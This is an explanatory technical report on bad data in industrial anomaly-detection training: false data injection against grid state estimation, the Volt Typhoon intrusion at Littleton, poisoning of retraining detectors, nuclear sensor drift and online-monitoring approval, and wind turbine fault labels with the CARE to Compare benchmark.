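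A replay does leave one trace, which is exact repetition. Real pressure signals contain random noise and almost never repeat exactly, whereas a 21-second loop repeats about 340 times in two hours. Even if a historian stored only one value a minute, the same seven values would recur in the same order every seven minutes. A search for exact repeats would find the loop, but it would miss false readings with realistic noise.

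### What the grid's residual test can certify

Power engineers have compared meter readings with one another since the 1970s. A control centre uses state estimation to calculate quantities that describe the whole network, such as the voltage angle at each bus, from these readings. It has more meters than unknowns, so some of the readings are redundant, and the network equations determine how the readings should relate to one another.

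Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, study this check for a simplified description of the grid called the DC model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state, e is the meter errors, and H is a table of numbers that depends on the network's layout and the properties of its lines. A program finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the gap between each reading and the value the estimate implies. If the overall size of these gaps (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data.

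Suppose lines A and B bring power into a substation and line C carries all of it away. The flow on C must equal the sum of the flows on A and B, so three meters measure two unknowns. The true flows are 60, 40 and 100 megawatts (MW), and each meter has a typical error of 1 MW. The best fit divides any mismatch equally among the three meters, so the residual is the mismatch divided by √3. A threshold of 1.96 gives a false alarm 5% of the time and accepts mismatches of up to 3.4 MW.

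| Readings | A | B | C | Residual | Estimate of A | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a small error | 61 | 40 | 100 | 0.6 | 60.7 | no |
| C false | 60 | 40 | 130 | 17.3 | 70 | yes |
| A and C false by the same amount | 90 | 40 | 130 | 0 | 90 | no |

When only C is false, the test raises an alarm but cannot identify which meter is wrong, because all three readings are 10 MW away from their estimates. When A and C are both 30 MW too high, the readings fit the equation exactly. Accurate meters would show the same numbers if the flow on A had really risen to 90 MW.

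Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that this holds for any network in the DC model. If the false amounts added to the readings equal Hc, where c is some change in the state, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. A small residual therefore certifies that the readings agree with each other and with the control centre's description of the network. It does not certify that either is correct. A developer who keeps only records that passed this test has removed many broken meters, but may have kept false readings that agree.

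Such an attack is difficult in practice. The attacker must know the current layout of the network, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are also in protected substations. However, Liu, Ning and Reiter found in simulations of a 300-bus grid that tampering with 10 of its 1,122 meters was usually enough to shift one chosen value. They note that the DC model is less accurate for large grids, and that experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

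### Littleton: an intruder in the "normal" data

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supply a small town in Massachusetts. In November 2023, the FBI called to warn the utility about an intrusion by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, the intruders had been in the utility's systems since February. China denies involvement.

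The American Public Power Association, a trade body, reports that the utility had installed sensors to monitor its OT network only a month or two before the call. Federal investigators then wanted to watch the intruders, so the network stayed exposed for about another month. All of the utility's monitoring data up to that point therefore came from a period when intruders had access. If a developer had used this data for normal-only training, the model could have learned to treat the intruders' activity as normal.

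The user records could have been misleading too. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that the intruders installed no malware and used stolen login details to pass as an employee. A developer who labelled records by account would have marked the intruders' activity as authorised.

Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to the equipment. Dragos, the security company that supplied the sensors, found them moving between computers "close to" the utility's OT. The American Public Power Association describes a flat network, in which anyone with an administrator's login could reach everything. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a magazine article, divisions within the network kept the intruders out of the OT section. CBS News reports that investigators caught them before they gained operational control.

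None of these accounts mentions a false pressure, voltage or log entry, and the intruders' presence does not prove that there was one. But The Record notes that Dragos could not share some details because of continuing police work, so the published evidence cannot rule it out. Network traffic from those months is a poor sample of normal operation, but the pump and voltage readings may be good. A developer could keep them if they agree with other evidence, such as readings that staff took by hand.

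The intruders took operating procedures and data on the grid's layout. The layout data would help someone falsify readings consistently, but would not reveal which lines and breakers were in use on a given day.

Littleton was one of about 200 known victims in 2023, and the campaign has continued. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the research group Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations. The hackers connect through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, which they can rebuild from different devices in under two minutes. Their sessions last about four hours on average. A developer who labels traffic using a list of known malicious addresses would miss any session that came through devices not yet on the list.

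### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Plants change over time, so a detector trained on last year's data may raise constant false alarms this year. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a detector that became useless on a later recording from the same testbed until its developers retrained it. But retraining also gives an intruder a way to influence the model.

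A simple detector might flag any tank level more than 20 mm away from the previous month's average. If the reported level rises steadily by 10 mm a month, it is never more than 15 mm above that average. After a year, the detector accepts a level 120 mm higher than the original without ever raising an alarm. An intruder could cause this, but ordinary sensor drift would have the same effect.

Kravchik and colleagues tested whether an intruder could exploit this in a neural-network detector. They assumed the intruder controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, and that only readings that raised no alarm could be used for retraining. They tried two methods on artificial signals and on simulated versions of seven attacks from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, one method got six of the seven attacks past it and the other got four.

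Several things limited the poisoning. In many of the tests on artificial signals, the false data had to be several times larger than the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues point out that during such a long attack, ordinary changes in the process could undo the effect, or an operator could notice it. The detector's design also capped the values it could learn to accept, and the calculations were too slow to use on a live plant.

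The tests also favoured the attacker in some ways. The detectors modelled only three or four signals for each attack, whereas SWaT records 51, and few real intruders would know a detector's exact settings. The study shows that a detector can't safely retrain automatically on whatever it has accepted, but not how often an attack on a real plant would succeed.

### Altered labels and logs

Labels may be an easier target than readings because there are so few of them. The industrial pump described earlier had seven marked faults, and the Texas grid log had 29 entries. Suppose ten of the 100 faults in the earlier rare-fault example are of one kind, and an intruder relabels all ten as normal. This changes only 0.01% of the 100,000 labels but leaves a supervised model with no correct example of that fault. Confident learning would probably miss the change because it relies on other correctly labeled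 examples.

Dragos reports that the group it links to Littleton has since copied configuration files and alarm data from engineers' computers, apparently to learn which conditions would shut a process down. The group is not known to have changed the data. But alarm data are a common source of labels, and someone who can reach them may also be able to edit them.

### Independent sensors and physical checks

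The best evidence against a false reading is a measurement that the intruder cannot change. Langner argues that staff at Natanz should eventually have heard the later attack, because it slowed 164 rotors from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped them up again. The malware could not control the sound, though staff would have had to take off their ear protection to hear it.

A second sensor wired to the same controller would not have helped, because the malware could replace both readings. Kravchik and colleagues note that backup sensors protect against faults but usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier with the main sensor, so an attacker who can reach one can reach the other. An independent sensor needs its own connection to the archive and preferably a different manufacturer.

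This is expensive, and the extra sensor also gives engineers false alarms to investigate. If two sensors that nobody has tampered with disagree by more than the permitted amount once in 10,000 readings, and the plant compares them every minute, engineers will have to investigate about one false alarm per pair each week.

Operators must also decide which sensor to trust. In the substation example, suppose the utility adds a protected second meter on line C, which correctly reads 100 MW while the others read 90, 40 and 130. The residual jumps to 23.2, so the program reports bad data. The correct meter is 18 MW away from its estimate, while the false reading on C is 12 MW away and A and B are each 6 MW away. A traditional cleaning program removes the reading with the largest residual, adjusted for its expected error, and repeats the test. Here it would remove the only meter that could expose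 the false readings, and the alarm would stop because the other three agree perfectly.

Liu, Ning and Reiter explain that bad readings that depend on each other can have this effect, and that engineers have developed better ways of choosing which reading to remove. A utility can also set the program never to discard a protected meter's readings automatically. Protecting every meter would cost too much, but their paper cites later research on the minimum number of protected meters needed to prevent these attacks.

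Physical rules, or invariants, can expose some false readings without new sensors. If water enters a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres at 3 cubic metres an hour and none leaves, the level must rise by 25 mm a minute. If the reported level stays constant for 12 minutes, either the level reading is 300 mm too low or the flow reading is wrong.

Engineers have to write these rules and update them whenever a crew adds a pipe or opens a bypass. The rules have the same weakness as the residual test, because an intruder who falsifies both the flow and the level can satisfy them. A leak also breaks the tank rule, so a developer who deletes every row that breaks it will delete records of real leaks along with the false readings.

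### Signed and access-controlled archives

Guidance on AI data security from the FBI and partner agencies recommends digital signatures, secure storage and provenance tracking (recording where data came from and who has changed them). ADMIN's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists the guidance's ten steps, including access controls and a signature on each trusted revision.

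A device signs a block of readings by using a secret key to calculate a code from them. If anyone later changes a value, the code no longer matches. Signing can't detect readings that were falsified before they were signed. At Natanz, the replayed readings would have passed this check if they had been signed after leaving the infected controller. Signing is therefore most useful close to the sensor, but it is also hardest to add there because much industrial equipment has little spare computing power and uses old communication methods with no security features.

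Access controls limit who can edit the archive, but an intruder with an employee's stolen login has that employee's permissions. Operators can reduce the risk by using separate logins for the archive and storing a copy that nobody can overwrite. The archive must still allow honest corrections, such as those the US grid teams made to event times and labels. If the archive saves each correction as a new signed version and keeps the old one, engineers can see who changed a label and reverse the change, but they also have more versions to store, keys to manage and approvals to wait for.

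Good provenance records are especially valuable after an intrusion. When Littleton learned in November that intruders had arrived in February, a developer with such records could have found every model trained on data from those months. Logs also help investigators. *Forensic Investigation of Industrial Control Systems* presents a method that traces an anomaly to its source using only the system's input and output logs. The method detected every attack anomaly on a partly simulated chemical plant, with a false-positive rate of 0.3% or less, but its conclusions would be unreliable if the intruder had edited the logs.

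### Frozen data, delayed retraining and comparisons between models

A frozen reference set is a recording that engineers have checked and stored where the retraining program cannot change it. In the tank example, a detector that always used the original average would flag the rising level after two months, whereas the retrained one never does.

However, the reference goes out of date. New pumps, recalibrated sensors and changes in demand all look like tampering when engineers compare them with an old recording. Engineers must therefore replace the reference from time to time, and each new recording could include an intruder's activity. Even the first recording may include it. Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years, according to a US advisory cited by The Record.

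Delayed retraining holds new data back for a fixed period before a model can train on them, which gives staff time to discover an intrusion. A three-month delay at Littleton would have kept the data from September to November out of the model, but not the data from February to August. A delay of about ten months would have excluded all of these data. However, the model would then be at least ten months out of date, which might make it useless where conditions change quickly. CISA and its partners list process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in OT.

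Engineers can also compare each new model with both the previous one and much older ones before using it. In the tank example, each monthly model differs from the previous one by only 10 mm, which looks harmless, but it differs from the model of a year earlier by 120 mm.

A list of dangerous situations that every new model must still flag, such as a full tank whose sensor reports a low level, is a better basis for the comparison than overall accuracy. The poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied is meant to make the detector accept one particular attack while otherwise working normally, so overall accuracy may not reveal it. Engineers can create the test cases by altering copies of recorded data, as Kravchik and colleagues did, without touching the plant. The test covers only situations that someone thought to include, and an engineer has to find the reason for every change in the results.

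Kravchik and colleagues also tested changes to the detector itself:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** Halving it meant that poisoning needed more false data, and it often failed. On SWaT, they could reduce the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. A plant with less steady operation would probably have less room to do so.
- **Longer sequences.** A detector that examined more readings at a time was usually harder to poison. The cost was a small loss in ordinary detection, with F1 falling from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40.
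- **Two detectors.** They ran one with short sequences and one with long sequences, and either could raise an alarm. For the larger of two artificial attacks, poisoning took 8 false samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the other alone, and 62 against both. The pair also needs more computing, and false alarms from either detector add to the total.

### Removing suspect samples

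Developers can also sanitise the data by deleting the most unusual samples before training. This removes crude false readings, but it can delete the rare real events that are most needed for training.

Suppose a developer deletes the most unusual 1% of the 100,000 windows in the rare-fault example. If those 1,000 windows include 90 of the 100 real faults, a supervised model has only 10 left to learn from. The same filter may miss almost all of the data from gradual poisoning, because the intruder keeps each false reading close to normal.

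In normal-only training, the filter is meant to remove faults, but it also removes unusual healthy readings, such as those from start-ups, storms and occasional use of a backup pump. The detector then raises false alarms whenever these events happen. If it retrains only on readings it did not flag, these events stay out of its training data and the false alarms continue. Excluding flagged readings from retraining also did not prevent the poisoning of Kravchik and colleagues' detector.

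Hart and colleagues found an unlogged anomaly in the Eastern grid data that was probably a generator failure. A filter that treated every unlogged anomaly as suspect would have discarded it.

Setting suspect samples aside is safer than deleting them. The developer can train one model with them and one without, then ask an engineer to examine the samples that make the two models disagree. Checking all 1,000 windows at five minutes each would take 83 hours and require someone who can tell a false reading from a real fault.

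## Nuclear plant instruments: training on faulty and drifting sensors

Sensors also give false readings without tampering. Nuclear plants are a useful case because their operators must show that safety instruments are accurate, and because several sensors usually measure the same quantity. Engineers have spent about 30 years developing software that compares these sensors' readings while the plant is running. Some of this software learns from old readings, so if a sensor was already wrong when they were recorded, the software treats its error as normal.

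### Five faults and their traces

The table shows how five common faults would change six hourly readings of the same pressure.

| Fault | Hour 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true pressure) | 100 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
| Bias: a constant error | 103 | 104 | 103 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
| Drift: a slowly growing error | 100 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| Stuck value: the reading stops changing | 100 | 101 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
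| Noise: random scatter | 97 | 104 | 101 | 95 | 103 | 100 |
| Dropout: readings are missing | 100 | 101 | – | – | 100 | 101 |

A bias is hard to find from one sensor alone because the trace still has the right shape. Drift can look like a real change in the plant. A stuck value is obvious when the measured quantity varies, but a nuclear plant at full power holds many quantities almost constant, so a stuck sensor can look normal.

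### Errors that the historian adds

To save space, many data historians store a reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points and the last stored tank level is 50%, the historian skips smaller fluctuations but stores a rise to 51%. When an engineer extracts the data, the program fills the gaps with straight lines between stored values or repeats the last stored value.

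| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Extracted with a straight line | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Extracted by repeating values | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The straight line makes a working sensor look as if it is drifting, and the repeated value makes it look stuck. Both also remove the normal noise, so a developer who sets alarm limits from the extracted data may make them too tight for live readings. If the historian pairs an old pressure reading with a new flow reading, the data will also contain a combination that never occurred in the plant.

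*Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), which University of Tennessee engineers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends setting the tolerance to zero and training only on values that the sensors actually measured. This takes more storage and cannot recover readings that a historian has already discarded.

### Calibration and redundant channels

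A pressure transmitter converts pressure into an electrical signal. Plants also use these transmitters to calculate level and flow from differences in pressure. According to Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company that sells monitoring software, US plants have to check their transmitters at the end of every fuel cycle, usually every 18 to 24 months, while the reactor is shut down for refuelling. Technicians take each one out of service, apply known pressures and adjust it if its readings are wrong. The work exposes them to radiation, and they sometimes damage a transmitter or leave it less accurate.

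Most calibration checks find nothing to correct. The NRC study reports that under 5% of instruments need adjustment, while the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation* of a newer monitoring method (2021) gives about 10% for transmitters. A calibration result is a good label for a sensor, but plants get only one per fuel cycle, and at least nine in ten show no fault. When a check does find an error, the result doesn't show when the error began.

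Between outages, operators can compare redundant channels, which are separate sensors that measure the same quantity. Most safety-critical quantities have three or four channels. If one reading moves away from the others, that sensor is probably at fault, but the comparison can't detect drift when all the sensors drift together.

### Fouled flow meters

Redundant channels that measure feedwater flow can share an error. Feedwater is the water a plant pumps in to make steam. Operators use its flow to calculate the reactor's thermal power, which must stay below a licensed limit. Many plants measure the flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe where the pressure falls as the water speeds up. The flow is proportional to the square root of this pressure drop.

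Corrosion products can build up in the venturi and increase the pressure drop. If the drop grows by 4%, the flow reading rises by about 2% (√1.04 ≈ 1.02) even though the flow is the same. The calculated power is then also about 2% too high, and operators reduce the real power to stay within the limit. A plant that normally generates 1,000 MW of electricity would lose about 20 MW. The opposite error is more dangerous because the reactor may exceed its limit. This can happen if engineers correct for the deposits and the deposits later break off, which makes the reading too low.

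Calibrating the transmitter does not reveal fouling, because the transmitter measures the pressure drop correctly. Comparing two transmitters on the same venturi does not reveal it either, because they will agree. Engineers need other measurements, such as steam flow, turbine pressure or the reading from an ultrasonic flow meter. A model can combine these readings, but it will learn the wrong relationship between them if its training data come from a year when the venturi was fouled.

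### Kernel regression with three stored states

Auto-associative kernel regression predicts what each sensor should read by comparing the current readings with stored healthy ones. The NRC study tested this method because it resembles commercial products whose details are secret.

Suppose sensors A, B and C measure the level of the same tank, and the model has stored three healthy states in which all the sensors read 50%, 52% and 54% respectively. The true level is now 52%, but C has drifted up by 2 percentage points, so the readings are 52%, 52% and 54%.

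1. **Compare.** The model calculates the distance from the current readings to each stored state, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distances are 4.90, 2.00 and 2.83.
2. **Weight.** It converts each distance to a weight with exp(−distance² / 2h²), the same formula that label spreading used for similar grid events. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With h = 2, the weights are 0.05, 0.61 and 0.37.
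3. **Average.** It divides each weight by their total, which gives shares of 5%, 59% and 36%. The prediction for every sensor is 0.05 × 50 + 0.59 × 52 + 0.36 × 54 = 52.6.
4. **Examine the residuals.** Subtracting the prediction from each reading gives −0.6 for A, −0.6 for B and +1.4 for C.

An alarm limit of 1 point would correctly flag only C. The models in the NRC study worked the same way but stored 500 states, which a program had selected from 30,000 sets of readings.

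The method works only in conditions similar to the stored ones. If the tank really filled to 60%, the model would still predict about 54%, and all three sensors would appear to be 6 points too high. The study therefore recommends a separate check that warns operators when the plant is outside the range of the training data.

### Spillover

In the example, C's drift also made the healthy sensors look wrong, and an alarm limit of 0.5 points would have flagged all three. Engineers call this effect spillover and measure it by dividing the change in a healthy sensor's prediction by the size of the fault. Here the spillover is 0.62 / 2 = 0.31.

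The NRC study found similar values in real data. With three sensors measuring the water level in a pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water, average spillover was between 0.27 and 0.36. With nine sensors measuring flows and pressures, it was between 0.05 and 0.15, probably because each sensor had less influence on the distances.

A faulty sensor also pulls its own prediction towards the false reading, which hides part of the fault. If s is the share of the drift that the prediction follows, then roughly

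smallest detectable drift = uncertainty of the prediction / (1 − s)

For one steam-flow sensor, s was 0.71, so only 29% of any drift appeared in the residual. The smallest drift the model could reliably detect in this sensor was 3.6%, while the usual goal is about 1%. Five of the nine sensors missed that goal, even though the engineers had trained the model on data with no visible faults.

### When the stored states already contain drift

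Now suppose C was already reading 2 points too high when the model stored its states. The stored states would be (50, 50, 52), (52, 52, 54) and (54, 54, 56). The current readings of 52, 52 and 54 match one of them exactly, so all the residuals are zero and the model does not detect the fault. When a technician corrects C, its reading falls to 52, its residual becomes −1.4, and the model raises an alarm.

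The NRC study added faults to the pressurizer data to see whether engineers could detect such errors before training. The table shows the correlation between sensors 1 and 3, which is close to 1 when they rise and fall together.

| Fault added to the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Sensor 3 stuck at its average for half the record | 0.974 |
| 30 sets of readings with large errors, out of 30,000 | 0.639 |
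| Sensor 3 drifting for the last two thirds of the record | 0.637 |
| Sensor 3 stuck at its maximum for half the record | 0.555 |
| Sensor 3 stuck at its minimum for half the record | 0.075 |

A low correlation exposed most of the faults, but a sensor stuck at its average value looked almost normal. The added drift was large, reaching three times the sensor's usual variation, so the test provides little evidence about small drifts. The study recommends using automatic checks and having a person look at plots of all the training data.

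The 30 errors affected only 0.1% of the record but seriously harmed the model's performance. Under one of the study's two methods, the range that should have contained 95% of sensor 3's residuals contained only 26%. The other method's ranges contained all of them but were so wide that they would also have hidden larger drifts. The errors probably had such a large effect because the program deliberately stores each sensor's highest and lowest readings, which would include many of the errors. They affected the nine-sensor model much less.

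### Approval by the US regulator

In 2000, the NRC accepted online monitoring in principle as a way to calibrate transmitters less often, but set 14 requirements for plants that wanted to use it. NRC staff noted in later questions to AMS that one of these concerned traceability. Comparing plant sensors with each other does not link a transmitter to an official measurement standard, as a manual calibration does. The Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* reports that the industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive, and did not use the approval.

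AMS then developed an alternative with government funding, according to the Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023). The NRC approved it in August 2021. It covers only transmitters that measure pressure, level or flow, and flags any whose readings drift too far from an estimate based on the whole redundant group.

Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025) states that plants must calculate this estimate both by simple averaging and by parity space, which gives less weight to readings that disagree with the others. Neither method uses kernel regression. A group average needs no stored states, so old drift cannot contaminate it, but spillover still occurs. In the tank example, C's drift raises the average to 52.7, and the residuals are almost the same as before.

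NRC staff were concerned that all the transmitters in a group might drift together. AMS supplied comparisons with manual calibrations for hundreds of transmitters, and none showed such a drift. The draft evaluation still set five conditions, which Florida Power & Light's request repeats:

- The plant must revise its operating rules to include the monitoring programme.
- Staff must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another part of the channel caused it.
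- If a plant has stopped testing how quickly its transmitters respond, it must check that its reasons still hold.
- The plant must set a "backstop" for each group, the longest time it can run without a manual calibration of at least one transmitter. This also preserves traceability.
- The plant must explain how it sets the limit for flagging drift if it does not use the AMS method.

The best field evidence comes from Sizewell B, a British plant that used online monitoring and manual calibration at the same time. The two gave the same result in 81.8% of cases. In another 17.7%, the software flagged a transmitter that the manual check found acceptable. In about 0.5%, the manual check found an error that the software missed.

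The 81.8% agreement with manual checks is a limited measure of the program's performance, because if 10% of transmitters needed adjustment, a program that never flagged anything would agree 90% of the time. Missed errors matter more than false alarms, which lead only to checks that the old schedule would have required anyway. At the same 10% rate, the program would have missed about one faulty transmitter in 20. The manual results can also be wrong. In the comparisons that AMS supplied, the few disagreements usually had a plausible explanation in the manual calibration, such as inaccurate test equipment.

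Normal operation also leaves part of a transmitter's range untested. A transmitter may have to trigger a shutdown at a pressure the plant never reaches in normal use, so its everyday readings are weak evidence of its accuracy there. The approved method also uses data from start-up and shutdown, which cover a wider range. If the plant still cannot show that a transmitter is accurate at the pressure where it must trigger a shutdown, it must keep calibrating that transmitter on a fixed schedule.

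AMS reports that the first plant to use the method was Vogtle in Georgia, where the NRC approved it for two reactors in June 2023. The NRC approved it for four more, at the Farley and Hatch plants, in January 2025. In October 2025, Florida Power & Light applied to use it on seven reactors at four plants and asked for a decision within a year of the NRC accepting the application for review, a deadline that would fall in late 2026 at the earliest. AMS counts 11 reactors in total with pending applications.

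### Repairing, masking and simulating faults

Engineers can replace a suspect reading with an estimate, which is called imputation. This works well for short gaps in slowly changing signals, such as the very brief gaps in PMU data. But if the model making the estimate has stored only healthy states, it can produce only mixtures of them.

Suppose feedwater flow and steam flow are equal in every stored state. A leak between the two meters then raises feedwater flow to 104 while steam flow stays at 100. Kernel regression will predict the same value for both, probably about 102. If a program replaces the readings with these predictions, it removes the difference of 4, which was the only sign of the leak.

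Like the filters for suspect samples described earlier, other kinds of cleaning can delete real events. Florida Power & Light's request lists saturated readings, which are stuck at the end of a sensor's range, among the data to exclude or clean before analysis. This is sensible for measuring drift, but a pressure surge can also saturate a sensor. Smoothing the signal could also remove the small fluctuations that the approved method uses to find blocked sensing lines.

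Masking means leaving the suspect reading out. If the model ignores C and compares only A and B with the original healthy states, it predicts 52 for all three sensors. C's residual is then 2 points and A and B have none, so the spillover disappears. Engineers who don't know which sensor is wrong can leave out each one in turn. The residual of the omitted sensor is −0.8 for A, −0.8 for B and +2.0 for C, so C stands out. With only two sensors, masking cannot show which is wrong. A model trained on masked data can also learn a misleading pattern. If crews always disconnect a sensor during repairs, for example, a supervised model may learn that a missing reading means a fault.

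Developers can also add artificial drifts, biases and dropouts to healthy data and train a model to recover the original values. As with staged attacks, they know exactly when each fault begins. However, the model may fail on faults that nobody simulated, such as a venturi that fouls for months and then suddenly clears. It will learn to reproduce any error already in the "healthy" data.

As with corrected labels, the archive should keep each original reading and flag the estimate that replaces it. A detector can then keep running on the estimate, and an engineer investigating an alarm can still see the original reading.

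## Wind turbines: labels from alarms and maintenance records

Wind farm operators can take labels from SCADA readings, usually stored as ten-minute averages, and from alarm logs, technicians' notes and work orders. These records often disagree about when a fault began and what it was.

### One gearbox in five records

In August 2017, the operator of the Teesside offshore wind farm in north-east England replaced the gearbox of turbine 14. Koltsidopoulos Papatzimos, Dawood and Thies (2018) report in *Data Insights from an Offshore Wind Turbine Gearbox Replacement* that metal was flaking off a bearing in the planetary stage, the part of the gearbox connected to the rotor. This damage, called spalling, was found early enough to replace the gearbox before it broke down.

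The table compares what each record contains. The study does not reproduce the technicians' notes or the work order, so the last two rows are invented examples, except for the replacement date.

| Record | Date of the fault | Description |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA readings | no clear start; low power from March to July 2017 | high-speed shaft 3–4 °C too warm |
| Alarm log | none | no gearbox alarms except for oil level |
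| Vibration monitor | after March 2017 | rising signal from the planet bearing |
| Technician's note | 12 June 2017 | "metal in oil, bearing?" |
| Work order | 24 August 2017 | "gearbox, corrective, replace" |

The damage did not appear in the alarm log because the extra heat stayed within the permitted range. Alarms are mainly meant to protect the turbine. For example, *Analysing Offshore Wind Turbine Stop Events* (Lee, 2019) describes a "gearbox oil high" alarm that shuts the turbine down when the oil passes a set temperature. A developer who relied on the alarm log would have labelled turbine 14 healthy until its gearbox failed.

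The descriptions also differ in their level of detail. A model trained on the work order's label, "gearbox", would treat a flaking bearing and a broken gear tooth as the same fault.

### Why a repair date is not a fault date

Cost affects when operators replace a part. ORE Catapult's *Owner-Led Offshore Wind Gearbox Replacement* (2018) describes two gearboxes that the Sheringham Shoal wind farm replaced before they failed. One could safely have run for longer, but replacing it later would have meant a second visit from a jack-up vessel, a ship that stands on the seabed to lift heavy parts. The replacement date therefore depended on avoiding a second visit as well as on the gearbox's condition.

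Developers often work backwards from the repair and label a fixed period before it as faulty. The length of this pre-failure window changes the labels a great deal. Suppose the Teesside bearing began to deteriorate on 1 April, 145 days before the replacement. With 144 ten-minute readings a day, three possible windows give these results:

| Window | Readings labelled "fault" | Damaged, but labelled "normal" | Healthy, but labelled "fault" |
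|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2,016 | 18,864 | 0 |
| 90 days | 12,960 | 7,920 | 0 |
| 180 days | 25,920 | 0 | 5,040 |

The best length for the period labelled as faulty before a failure depends on the fault and the sensor. A bearing can wear for months, while an electrical part may fail in seconds. Koltsidopoulos Papatzimos and colleagues cite estimates that vibration monitoring can reveal a fault up to a year ahead, and SCADA readings up to three months ahead. Data recorded six months before a failure could therefore provide useful fault examples for a vibration model but show nothing unusual in the temperature readings used by another model.

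Developers can also leave the doubtful period unlabelled. *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems* (Wittkopp, 2024) does this with computer logs whose failure times are only roughly known. It treats log lines close to a reported failure as unknown, and the model learns which of them are abnormal.

The Teesside team avoided choosing a window by labelling readings from before the replacement "warning" and readings from after it "healthy". Their best classifier correctly labelled 92% of the warning readings and 97% of the healthy ones. These results are weak evidence that it would detect the next failing gearbox, because all the warnings came from one fault and the random split divided readings taken minutes apart between the training and test sets. The classifier may also have learned other differences between the two periods. For example, the oil was unusually hot for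 two months after the replacement because the turbine was producing more energy.

### Alarms, stoppages and failures

One failure can also set off many alarms. Leahy, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with Data Quality for Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring and Reliability Analyses*, review studies that tried to trace stoppages to their causes. In a US database of 800 to 900 turbines, analysts classed 63.7% of the downtime as "other" because they could not link the alarms to a particular part. Staff on a European project found that alarms did not always indicate the real cause, so they went through monthly reports and service records by hand. Maintenance logs usually describe failures more accurately, but some exist only on paper, and many are incomplete or hard to read.

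Even with good records, analysts have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a turbine stops unexpectedly for 40 minutes until a technician restarts it on site, without repairing anything. Leahy and colleagues describe three studies with different definitions of failure. The first definition includes this stop because it covers any unplanned stop that needs someone on site. The second covers only stops of at least an hour, and the third only repairs and replacements, so both exclude it. A model trained on labels from one study would appear to make mistakes when tested on labels from another.

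### The CARE to Compare dataset

In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) combined several kinds of record to build a public test for early fault detection. Their dataset contains 89 years of ten-minute readings from 36 turbines. Five are at an onshore wind farm in Portugal (farm A), and the others are at two German offshore farms (B and C). The readings form 95 cases, each with a year of training data and a test period of 4 to 98 days. In about half the cases, the test period leads up to a fault.

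Gück and colleagues labelled each case "anomaly" or "normal" and decided when each anomaly began. They based the case labels on operators' feedback, service reports, fault logbooks and inspection of the data. For farms B and C, this evidence also helped them decide the start times. For farm A, they had only a logbook with the start time of each fault, so they searched the earlier readings for a plausible beginning of the anomaly.

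Each reading also has a status code, such as normal operation, idling, service or fault, which developers use to select healthy training data. At farms B and C, the codes come from the turbines' operating modes and service reports. Farm A had no such records, so the team marked the 14 days before every fault as faulty and the three days after it as service.

One farm A case was labelled "normal" even though a gearbox bearing was damaged during the test period. Fraunhofer IEE's *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2025), the current version of the dataset, lists the correction, which changed the totals from 44 anomalies and 51 normal cases to 45 and 50. Under the old label, a detector that found the damage would have lost points for a false alarm.

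The CARE score combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = (coverage + earliness + reliability + 2 × accuracy) / 5

- **Coverage** is an F-score for individual readings in the anomaly cases. It penalises false alarms more than missed readings.
- **Earliness** is the share of the anomaly that the detector flags. Readings in the first half have full weight, which then falls to zero by the time of the fault.
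- **Reliability** is the same kind of F-score, but for whole cases. A counter goes up by one for each flagged reading and down by one for each unflagged reading, and the case counts as an alarm if the counter reaches 72. Twelve hours of continuous flags would be enough.
- **Accuracy** is the share of readings in the normal cases that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

A detector that finds no anomalies scores zero. If its accuracy is below 0.5, that accuracy becomes its score.

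In the original tests, an autoencoder scored 0.66 and random guessing scored 0.5. An isolation forest, which flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest, did no better than guessing because it flagged too many healthy readings.

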